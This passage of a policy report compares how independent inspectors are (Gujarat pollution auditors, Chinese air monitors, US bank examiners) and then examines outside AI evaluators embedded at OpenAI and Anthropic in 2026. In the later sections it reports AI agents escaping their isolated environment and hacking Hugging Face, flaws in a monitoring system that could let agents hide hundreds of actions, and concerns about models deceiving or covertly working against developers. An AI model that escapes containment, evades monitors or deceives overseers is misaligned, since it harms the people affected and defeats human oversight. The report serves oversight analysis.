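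The board is also a poor substitute for routine inspection. It usually investigates after an accident, when it has wreckage, recordings and a strong reason to look closely. The Southwest inspectors were trying to stop aircraft with undetected cracks from flying, and the Boeing representative raised concerns about MCAS while the design could still be changed. The NTSB would not ordinarily have examined either case until something went wrong in flight.

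## Measured effects: pollution auditors in Gujarat, air monitors in China and US bank examiners

The NTSB's investigations and the inquiries into Deepwater Horizon, Piper Alpha and Fukushima all started from disasters. Such investigators learn a lot about one failure, but they rarely study similar plants, with similar reporting lines, where nothing went wrong. Without that comparison, they can only guess how much the reporting line mattered. Economists have made such comparisons in India, China and the United States by measuring how findings changed when similar plants, or the same bank, came under a different arrangement.

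### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

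The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. Teams could lose their certificates for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

These rules did little good, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely read them. Companies asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator did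 not follow up on them, but they lost.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010, using 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been much alike at the start, and a large difference between them later would probably be due to the new rules.

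In the trial group, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew about these repeat measurements, but the visits were unannounced and typically came ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

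Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Share of pollution readings | Ordinary plants | Trial plants |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
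| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The trial therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths and made reports of compliance much more credible. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about 34% of the readings they reported as within the limit at ordinary plants were really above it, compared with about 8% at trial plants.

Advance notice of audits could explain some of the gap at ordinary plants, but probably not most of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so they might have run their pollution controls only for the audit, and an honest auditor would then have recorded lower pollution. But the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with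 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. An auditor who skips the measurement has no reason to invent a very low reading, because one just under the limit attracts just as little attention.

The same audit firms gave more accurate reports when the arrangement rewarded accuracy, so the trial did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a trial plant than at an ordinary one.

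### Did the factories become cleaner?

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits to see whether honest reports had led to less pollution. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the trial group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. At plants that discharged waste water without further treatment, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams a litre on a common measure of how much oxygen the water would consume, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

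The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, but they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

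The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power company to disconnect the plant in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to lose from an accurate report than a plant slightly over the limit did.

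Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the net benefit at $6,000 per plant, using rough figures for the harm from pollution and the cost of reducing it. They warned that the effect might fade after two years if the staff who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Why nobody can tell which change worked

The researchers changed how plants got their auditors, who paid those auditors and who checked their work, all at the same plants, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the whole package. Testing every combination of just these three changes would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each, too few for reliable results. Some combinations would also have made little sense. A flat fee from a common pool does not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and repeat measurements do little to deter leniency if it still wins an auditor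 more clients.

Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors honest. The fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, so the average auditor did not gain financially by becoming honest.

Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped in its own right. When the bonuses began, the pollution auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at trial plants, while it stayed level at ordinary plants. But the bonuses began at every trial plant at once, at the start of the second year, so another change at that time could have contributed.

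There is tentative evidence that the repeat measurements also made reporting more accurate. Audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients, presumably because the firms realised that someone might check the others.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to assess because it applied to every trial plant from the start. A government that adopted only the common pool, or only the repeat measurements, would have no good reason to expect the full effect.

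### Who selects, pays, checks and receives

People who call an inspector "independent" may mean any of four things, and the Gujarat trial changed three of them.

| Question | Ordinary audits | Audits in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool |
| Who checks the auditor's accuracy? | The regulator, with little effort | Independent engineering colleges |
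| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

Congress's 2020 reform of aircraft certification did nearly the opposite of the Gujarat reform. It gave engineers a direct line to the FAA but left manufacturers choosing and paying them. The success in Gujarat is therefore poor evidence that the American reform will work and, if anything, a reason to worry about leaving selection and payment unchanged. The same concern applies when an AI developer pays the organisation that tests its models, even if the results are public.

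The trial also did not test how the regulator responds to an honest report. The auditors worked for private firms and had no licensing decisions to defend. The new arrangement would not have stopped officials at the regulator from ignoring a reading because they had approved the plant themselves.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Like the companies in Gujarat that paid for convenient readings, local officials in China had reasons to want low ones. The central government set targets for reducing air pollution, and local governments reported their own progress towards them, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Local officials could therefore influence the evidence of whether they had met their targets.

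Chinese cities later switched to automatic monitors on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of recorded PM10 (particles small enough to breathe in) just before and just after the switches. Recorded levels rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, a city with a true level of 135 had been reporting about 100, which is 26% too low.

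Actual pollution depends on factors such as weather, traffic and factory output. These are unlikely to change sharply on the day a city replaces its monitors, and even less likely to do so in many cities that switch on different days. A dust storm might coincide with one city's switch, but it would soon pass, whereas the recorded increase lasted. This is the main reason to attribute the jump to the change in measurement rather than to dirtier air.

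The comparison identifies the effect of changing the measurement method, which may include honest errors in the older method as well as deliberate falsification. In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found that cities had under-reported more where true pollution was higher and where people were poorer. The link with pollution suggests deliberate manipulation, since officials in dirty cities had more to hide, but the link with poverty is more ambiguous because poorer cities might also have had worse equipment.

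The false figures made the air look cleaner than it was, which probably harmed people who believed them by leading many to buy too little protection. After cities automated their monitors, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches predict purchases well.

Automation protects the measurement without changing whom the official reports to. It suits quantities that an instrument can record continuously. It would be less useful for determining whether an airline has repaired a crack properly or whether a drug factory's records are genuine, because those findings depend on an inspector's judgement.

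### Coal mines under local control

China also moved control of coal mine safety between levels of government. An early draft by Jia and Nie, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), uses provincial figures from 1995 to 2005 to compare the years of local control, 1998 to 2000, with the periods of central control before and after. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), reports that local control was associated with higher death rates.

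Jia and Nie's explanation is collusion. A dangerous mining method may produce more coal at lower cost, and a local government close to the mine owners may let them use it. In their model, deaths rise as control becomes more local and fall as the media pay more attention. The effect of local control fits Tirole's suggestion that hidden deals are easier to maintain in long relationships, which local officials and mine owners are likely to have.

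The evidence is stronger because control moved in both directions. A steady improvement in mining equipment could explain a fall in deaths after 2000, but not a rise while control was local. But the local period lasted only three years, and coal prices or the number of small mines might also have changed during it. The result is therefore a correlation, and much weaker evidence than the random assignment in Gujarat.

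Deaths are also an unusual measure of an inspectorate. They matter more than the number of findings and are harder to hide, though officials can still hide some. If local officials concealed more deaths when they were in charge, the true increase was larger than the recorded one.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

American bank examination is closer to the question of licences. A bank needs a charter to operate, and many banks get theirs from a state. The state's banking department then examines the bank, so its examiners are inspectors who work for the licensing body. A federal agency also examines the bank, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and has to pay when a bank fails.

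Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Congress encouraged this in the 1994 Riegle Act to spare banks two examinations in the same year. After each examination, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to meet demands for cash) and sensitivity to market risk.

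State and federal examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, which largely prevents banks from choosing whichever regulator they expect to be more lenient. Without it, comparing state and federal ratings would be misleading, because weak banks might make that choice. A bank can't bring forward the state's turn when its loans go bad, so over many banks and years both sets of examiners should see banks in similar condition.

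*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks, using about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal ratings were 0.095 points worse on average, equivalent to federal examiners rating about one bank in ten a full grade worse than state examiners would have. The difference was about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings over time.

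Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A bank's rating therefore tended to worsen when federal examiners came and recover somewhat when state examiners returned. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. These figures come mainly from healthy banks, because a bank joined the rotation only if its latest rating was 1 or 2.

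Some banks also prepared for the stricter federal examiners by recording more bad loans and lower profits in the six months before an examination. This would have narrowed the gap in ratings if the banks were correcting problems before the examiners could criticise them. The engineering colleges in Gujarat prevented such preparation by arriving unannounced.

### Were the state examiners protecting their licences?

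Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the gap to concern for the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened it by about half, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about a fifth. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. They may have feared that a bad rating would lead to a closure or merger and cost the state jobs and loans.

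Weaker resources seem to have mattered too. State examiners were closer to federal ones where more of them had at least five years' experience, and some evidence suggested that training helped. A department's budget and number of examiners made no clear difference.

The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved into finance, perhaps because banks hired the best ones. General measures of corruption in a state did not explain the gap either.

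These explanations do not rule out the conflict that concerns this report. A state examiner who gives a bank a bad rating may embarrass colleagues who granted its charter, whereas a federal examiner's agency did not charter the bank. State departments also charge banks fees based on their size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. The gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average. Fees could explain this, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. The fixed schedule makes it possible to measure the combined effect of all the differences between state and federal examiners, but not the separate effect of the charter.

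The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a useful comparison because it is a federal agency that both charters and examines national banks. If granting charters makes an agency lenient, OCC examiners should resemble the states' examiners more than the FDIC's. Agarwal and colleagues compared ratings of the same bank under different regulators and found that the OCC was about as lenient as the states, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were stricter. But the OCC estimate depends on the few banks that changed charter, and it is so imprecise that the OCC could be much stricter or much more lenient than the states. The researchers drew no conclusion from it.

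An exchange during the 2008 financial crisis shows how such leniency might arise. At an FDIC board meeting that November, FDIC chair Sheila Bair asked why the OCC had given Citigroup's liquidity a middling 3 when the OCC was close to having to shut the company's national banks. John Dugan, the head of the OCC, replied that the rating was based on how the bank would look after the rescue they were about to approve. Bair answered that the FDIC did not rate other banks that way. The OCC, the licensing agency, had given the more lenient rating, though Dugan may simply have been confident that the board would approve the rescue.

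### Was the stricter rating the right one?

That exchange appears in a letter from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), which represents the state officials who charter and regulate banks. CSBS was responding to an early draft of the bank study. It had an obvious interest in defending its members, but it knew how examinations worked, and some of its objections are serious.

It said that state and federal examiners share information and often attend each other's meetings with a bank, particularly before a downgrade. In joint examinations the two agencies agree on the rating, so crediting it to whichever agency led the visit makes little sense. Agarwal and colleagues later reported that their results did not change when they left out the larger banks that normally had joint examinations. Ordinary consultation should also make the two agencies' ratings more alike. It would be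 a problem only if the agencies tended to delay downgrades they had already agreed on until the federal agency's turn to examine the bank.

CSBS also objected to the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. Examiners have to use judgement, and state examiners may know local conditions better. It argued that the disagreement between the body that charters a bank and the one that insures its deposits was deliberate and productive.

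The best reply is that states with more bank failures also had a wider gap between federal and state ratings, and that a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had previously rated it worse than state examiners had. The second result is not fully independent of the ratings, because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5. The researchers controlled for the bank's earlier ratings, which reduces this weakness but does not remove it. The link with failures could also arise because a bad local economy both ruined banks and made state examiners more lenient.

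Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw a bank in every cycle. Afterward, state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points compared with those of similar federally chartered banks and savings institutions. Halving the visits from the stricter examiners therefore seems to have made the average rating more lenient, though some of the earlier strictness may have been unnecessary.

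The abstract of the 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistent regulation "adversely impacts" effectiveness, whereas the published abstract has "may adversely impact". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the study is strong evidence that the examiners' employer affects the rating but weaker evidence about which employer's ratings are more accurate.

### The missing experiment

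None of these studies compares inspectors who work for a licensing official with inspectors who have a separate boss inside the same agency. A regulator could test this by adapting the Gujarat trial. It would randomly assign each inspection to be supervised by either a licensing manager or a chief inspector. A team that reported to neither would then reinspect a random sample of those plants without warning.

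The trial would need about 550 inspections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example of 1,000 plants, where inspectors report serious defects at 8% of plants if nobody interferes and at 4% if managers suppress half of these findings. The NRC oversees too few reactors for this, but the FDA could complete such a trial in about a year and a half at the rate it inspected foreign drug factories in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. The repeat inspections would also reveal serious defects that inspectors had seen but left out of their drafts, although the FDA would have to distinguish these from defects the inspectors had failed to notice.

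## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

Nobody has run such a trial with the people who test AI systems, so readers have to judge their findings largely by the terms they work under. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In 2026 several became embedded evaluators, with staff working inside a developer and using its internal systems. Unlike the FAA's representatives at Boeing, these staff are not employed by the company they examine, but they need its permission to enter.

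### What evaluators do, and who has a decision to defend

Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure the model's abilities, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures. If a result is worrying, the developer can add safeguards or postpone the release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a modest role for outside evaluators, who can help confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise.

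These tests miss an unknown number of problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure results meant much outside the specific settings of a test. A clean report may therefore be weak evidence of safety even when the evaluator is honest.

Most AI models need no licence, so the person with a decision to defend is usually the executive who releases the model, whose company also expects to make money from it. Governments sometimes intervene. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet of an American licensing regime, though one without defined standards. Officials who approve models this way also have decisions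 to defend.

Developers have also controlled much of what the public learns from outside tests. In 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and other outside groups tested OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed developers about their safety practices, that it reported such groups' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. The company therefore decided which findings met that description.

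METR had more control over its next large exercise, which covered several developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models and other non-public information with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

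Evaluators have published unwelcome conclusions under such conditions. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the company framed the questions. But METR could probably criticise Anthropic's reasoning without revealing much that the company wanted to keep secret.

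### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how the agents behaved. Two worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

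OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had only about 285 transcripts of agents' work on the first two visits, but OpenAI gave them 1,196 on the last. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

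The scope was a more serious limit than the access. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, as was whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the period to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed chances to spot the activity as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. None of the seven questions covered the managers who missed those chances, although they had the most to fear from an inquiry.

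OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. METR also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can be fairly confident that no major finding was removed at this stage.

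The investigators may still have softened some findings themselves. They wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They admitted that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

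Inspectors rarely admit to such pressure. At the FDA and Boeing, the evidence of it came from surveys and whistleblowers, whereas these investigators disclosed it in their own report. The disclosure does them credit, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. A fee could not have caused the problem, because METR took none, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators worried about future invitations, which a government inspector with a legal right of entry does not need.

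They also depended on OpenAI's technology to read the evidence. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors and often accepted the culprits' version of events. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but could not rule it out. Using a different developer's model for some of the analysis would have provided a useful check.

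### September's promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, and the company said within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also endorsed embedding evaluators.

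More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 200, and they included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. They asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators should control what they write. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
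- Companies should admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to contact the company's board directly and to publish their evidence, after redactions that have a time limit and only a few permitted grounds.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unflattering report.
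- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

These conditions cover payment and publication well, but they let each company choose its evaluators. They also don't include repeat checks like those that helped expose inaccurate auditors in Gujarat. If two evaluators examined the same model without seeing each other's results, a large difference between their findings would at least show readers that something needed explaining.

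In late September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord did not specify how evaluators should work or who should choose them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

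That same week OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, which means making models act as people intend. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The others were Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

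Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both their account and the company's.

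OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI declined to discuss details because it generally kept employment matters private. The three researchers also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

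Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what information was shared. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a developer has to be able to punish real leaks. But even if they were justified, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Employees who remember what happened to METR's main contact may answer questions narrowly or leave out a problem that nobody asked about, and an evaluator cannot detect such an omission. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell embedded evaluators.

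### The argument over who controls publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, less than a month after promising them editorial freedom. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

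Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operated. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

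During the talks, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. The following week it announced an agreement giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

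Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. New evaluators therefore have to please Anthropic, or at least not alarm it, before they can publish freely. Some probation is reasonable for people handling secrets, but evaluators are likely to be most cautious while they hope for promotion.

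Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there by agreement with the company and lacks the legal authority of bank examiners. Anthropic did encourage employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which should make candid answers more likely.

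### The first reports

OpenAI ran its first pilot of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face inquiry. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

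OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. If OpenAI did patch them, the evaluation made its systems safer, even though the public could learn little from it. A return visit to test the patches would be fairly cheap and would give outsiders better reason to believe the patches worked.

In a longer report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

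Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up AI development, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. AI differs in this respect from most of the industries described earlier, where publishing evidence such as an inspector's photographs of a corroded pipe does not usually create new hazards.

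The report is a poor test of whether METR can publish something that Anthropic dislikes. Faster progress alarms people who worry about AI but may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish also stressed that the work had begun before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

### The agreements, term by term

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

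| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring system | METR sets priorities within a narrower scope than it had proposed |
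| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI pays no fee, approves the staff and bars results on internal models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Models' abilities, weaknesses under attack and behaviour | Anthropic pays; the two were still settling access and reporting in October |
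| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |

Payment differs most between the nonprofits and Faculty. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so a damning report could cost it much more than its evaluation fee. The joint group seems to conflict with the open letter's condition on other significant business.

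OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the work starts and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone. But a company could also use them to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports, and Transluce would have trouble proving it. Publishing the number of people rejected would help a little.

Apollo, a research organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Under unusual interview rules, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let Apollo disclose a refusal to confirm and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The restriction on publishing guards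 against spreading gossip or an employee's honest mistake. But Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what an employee said to get it confirmed, and managers might then guess who said it. After the October dismissals, some employees may not want to take that risk.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The earlier example shows how much this right can help readers. Managers who suppressed 40 findings raised the risk behind a clean report to 6.3%. If inspectors had been able to mark those 40 reports as affected by redactions, readers would not have mistaken them for clean ones, and the risk behind the remaining clean reports would have fallen back to 2.2%. The right protects readers only if evaluators use it whenever a redaction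 matters, including when they hope to be invited back.

METR says Google, Meta and Amazon have also taken part in its pilot risk assessments. In June, Google proposed audits of advanced models under government oversight. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about how outsiders will work on their premises.

### Following a finding through Transluce's agreement

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* on 13 November. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts.

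Suppose Transluce discovers a test that regularly misses a certain kind of lie. It first needs enough evidence to be sure, which may mean asking OpenAI for more transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to provide them, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal could still prevent Transluce from confirming the problem, but readers would know what it had been unable to examine.

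If the lies came from a released model, Transluce can write up the finding as it likes, subject to OpenAI's requests to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, but it cannot publish the result at all if they came from an internal model. This is the harshest of the terms, because new dangers may well appear first in models that the company has not released. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal, and METR could describe its behaviour at length, but Transluce could not publish a similar account under its agreement.

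Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce raises disagreements about access or redactions first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee. If that process fails, it can also approach the committee directly. Executives who want a model released therefore cannot keep a bad result from the directors who oversee safety. The FAA's inspectors at Southwest had no comparable route in 2007.

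But the committee is part of OpenAI's own oversight, and the published terms do not require it to reply to Transluce's reports or act on them. If the committee had accepted the release of a model that Transluce later criticised, its members would have their own decision to defend. They could make the arrangement more credible by publishing a short response to each report that states how many serious findings were withheld from the public.

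### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

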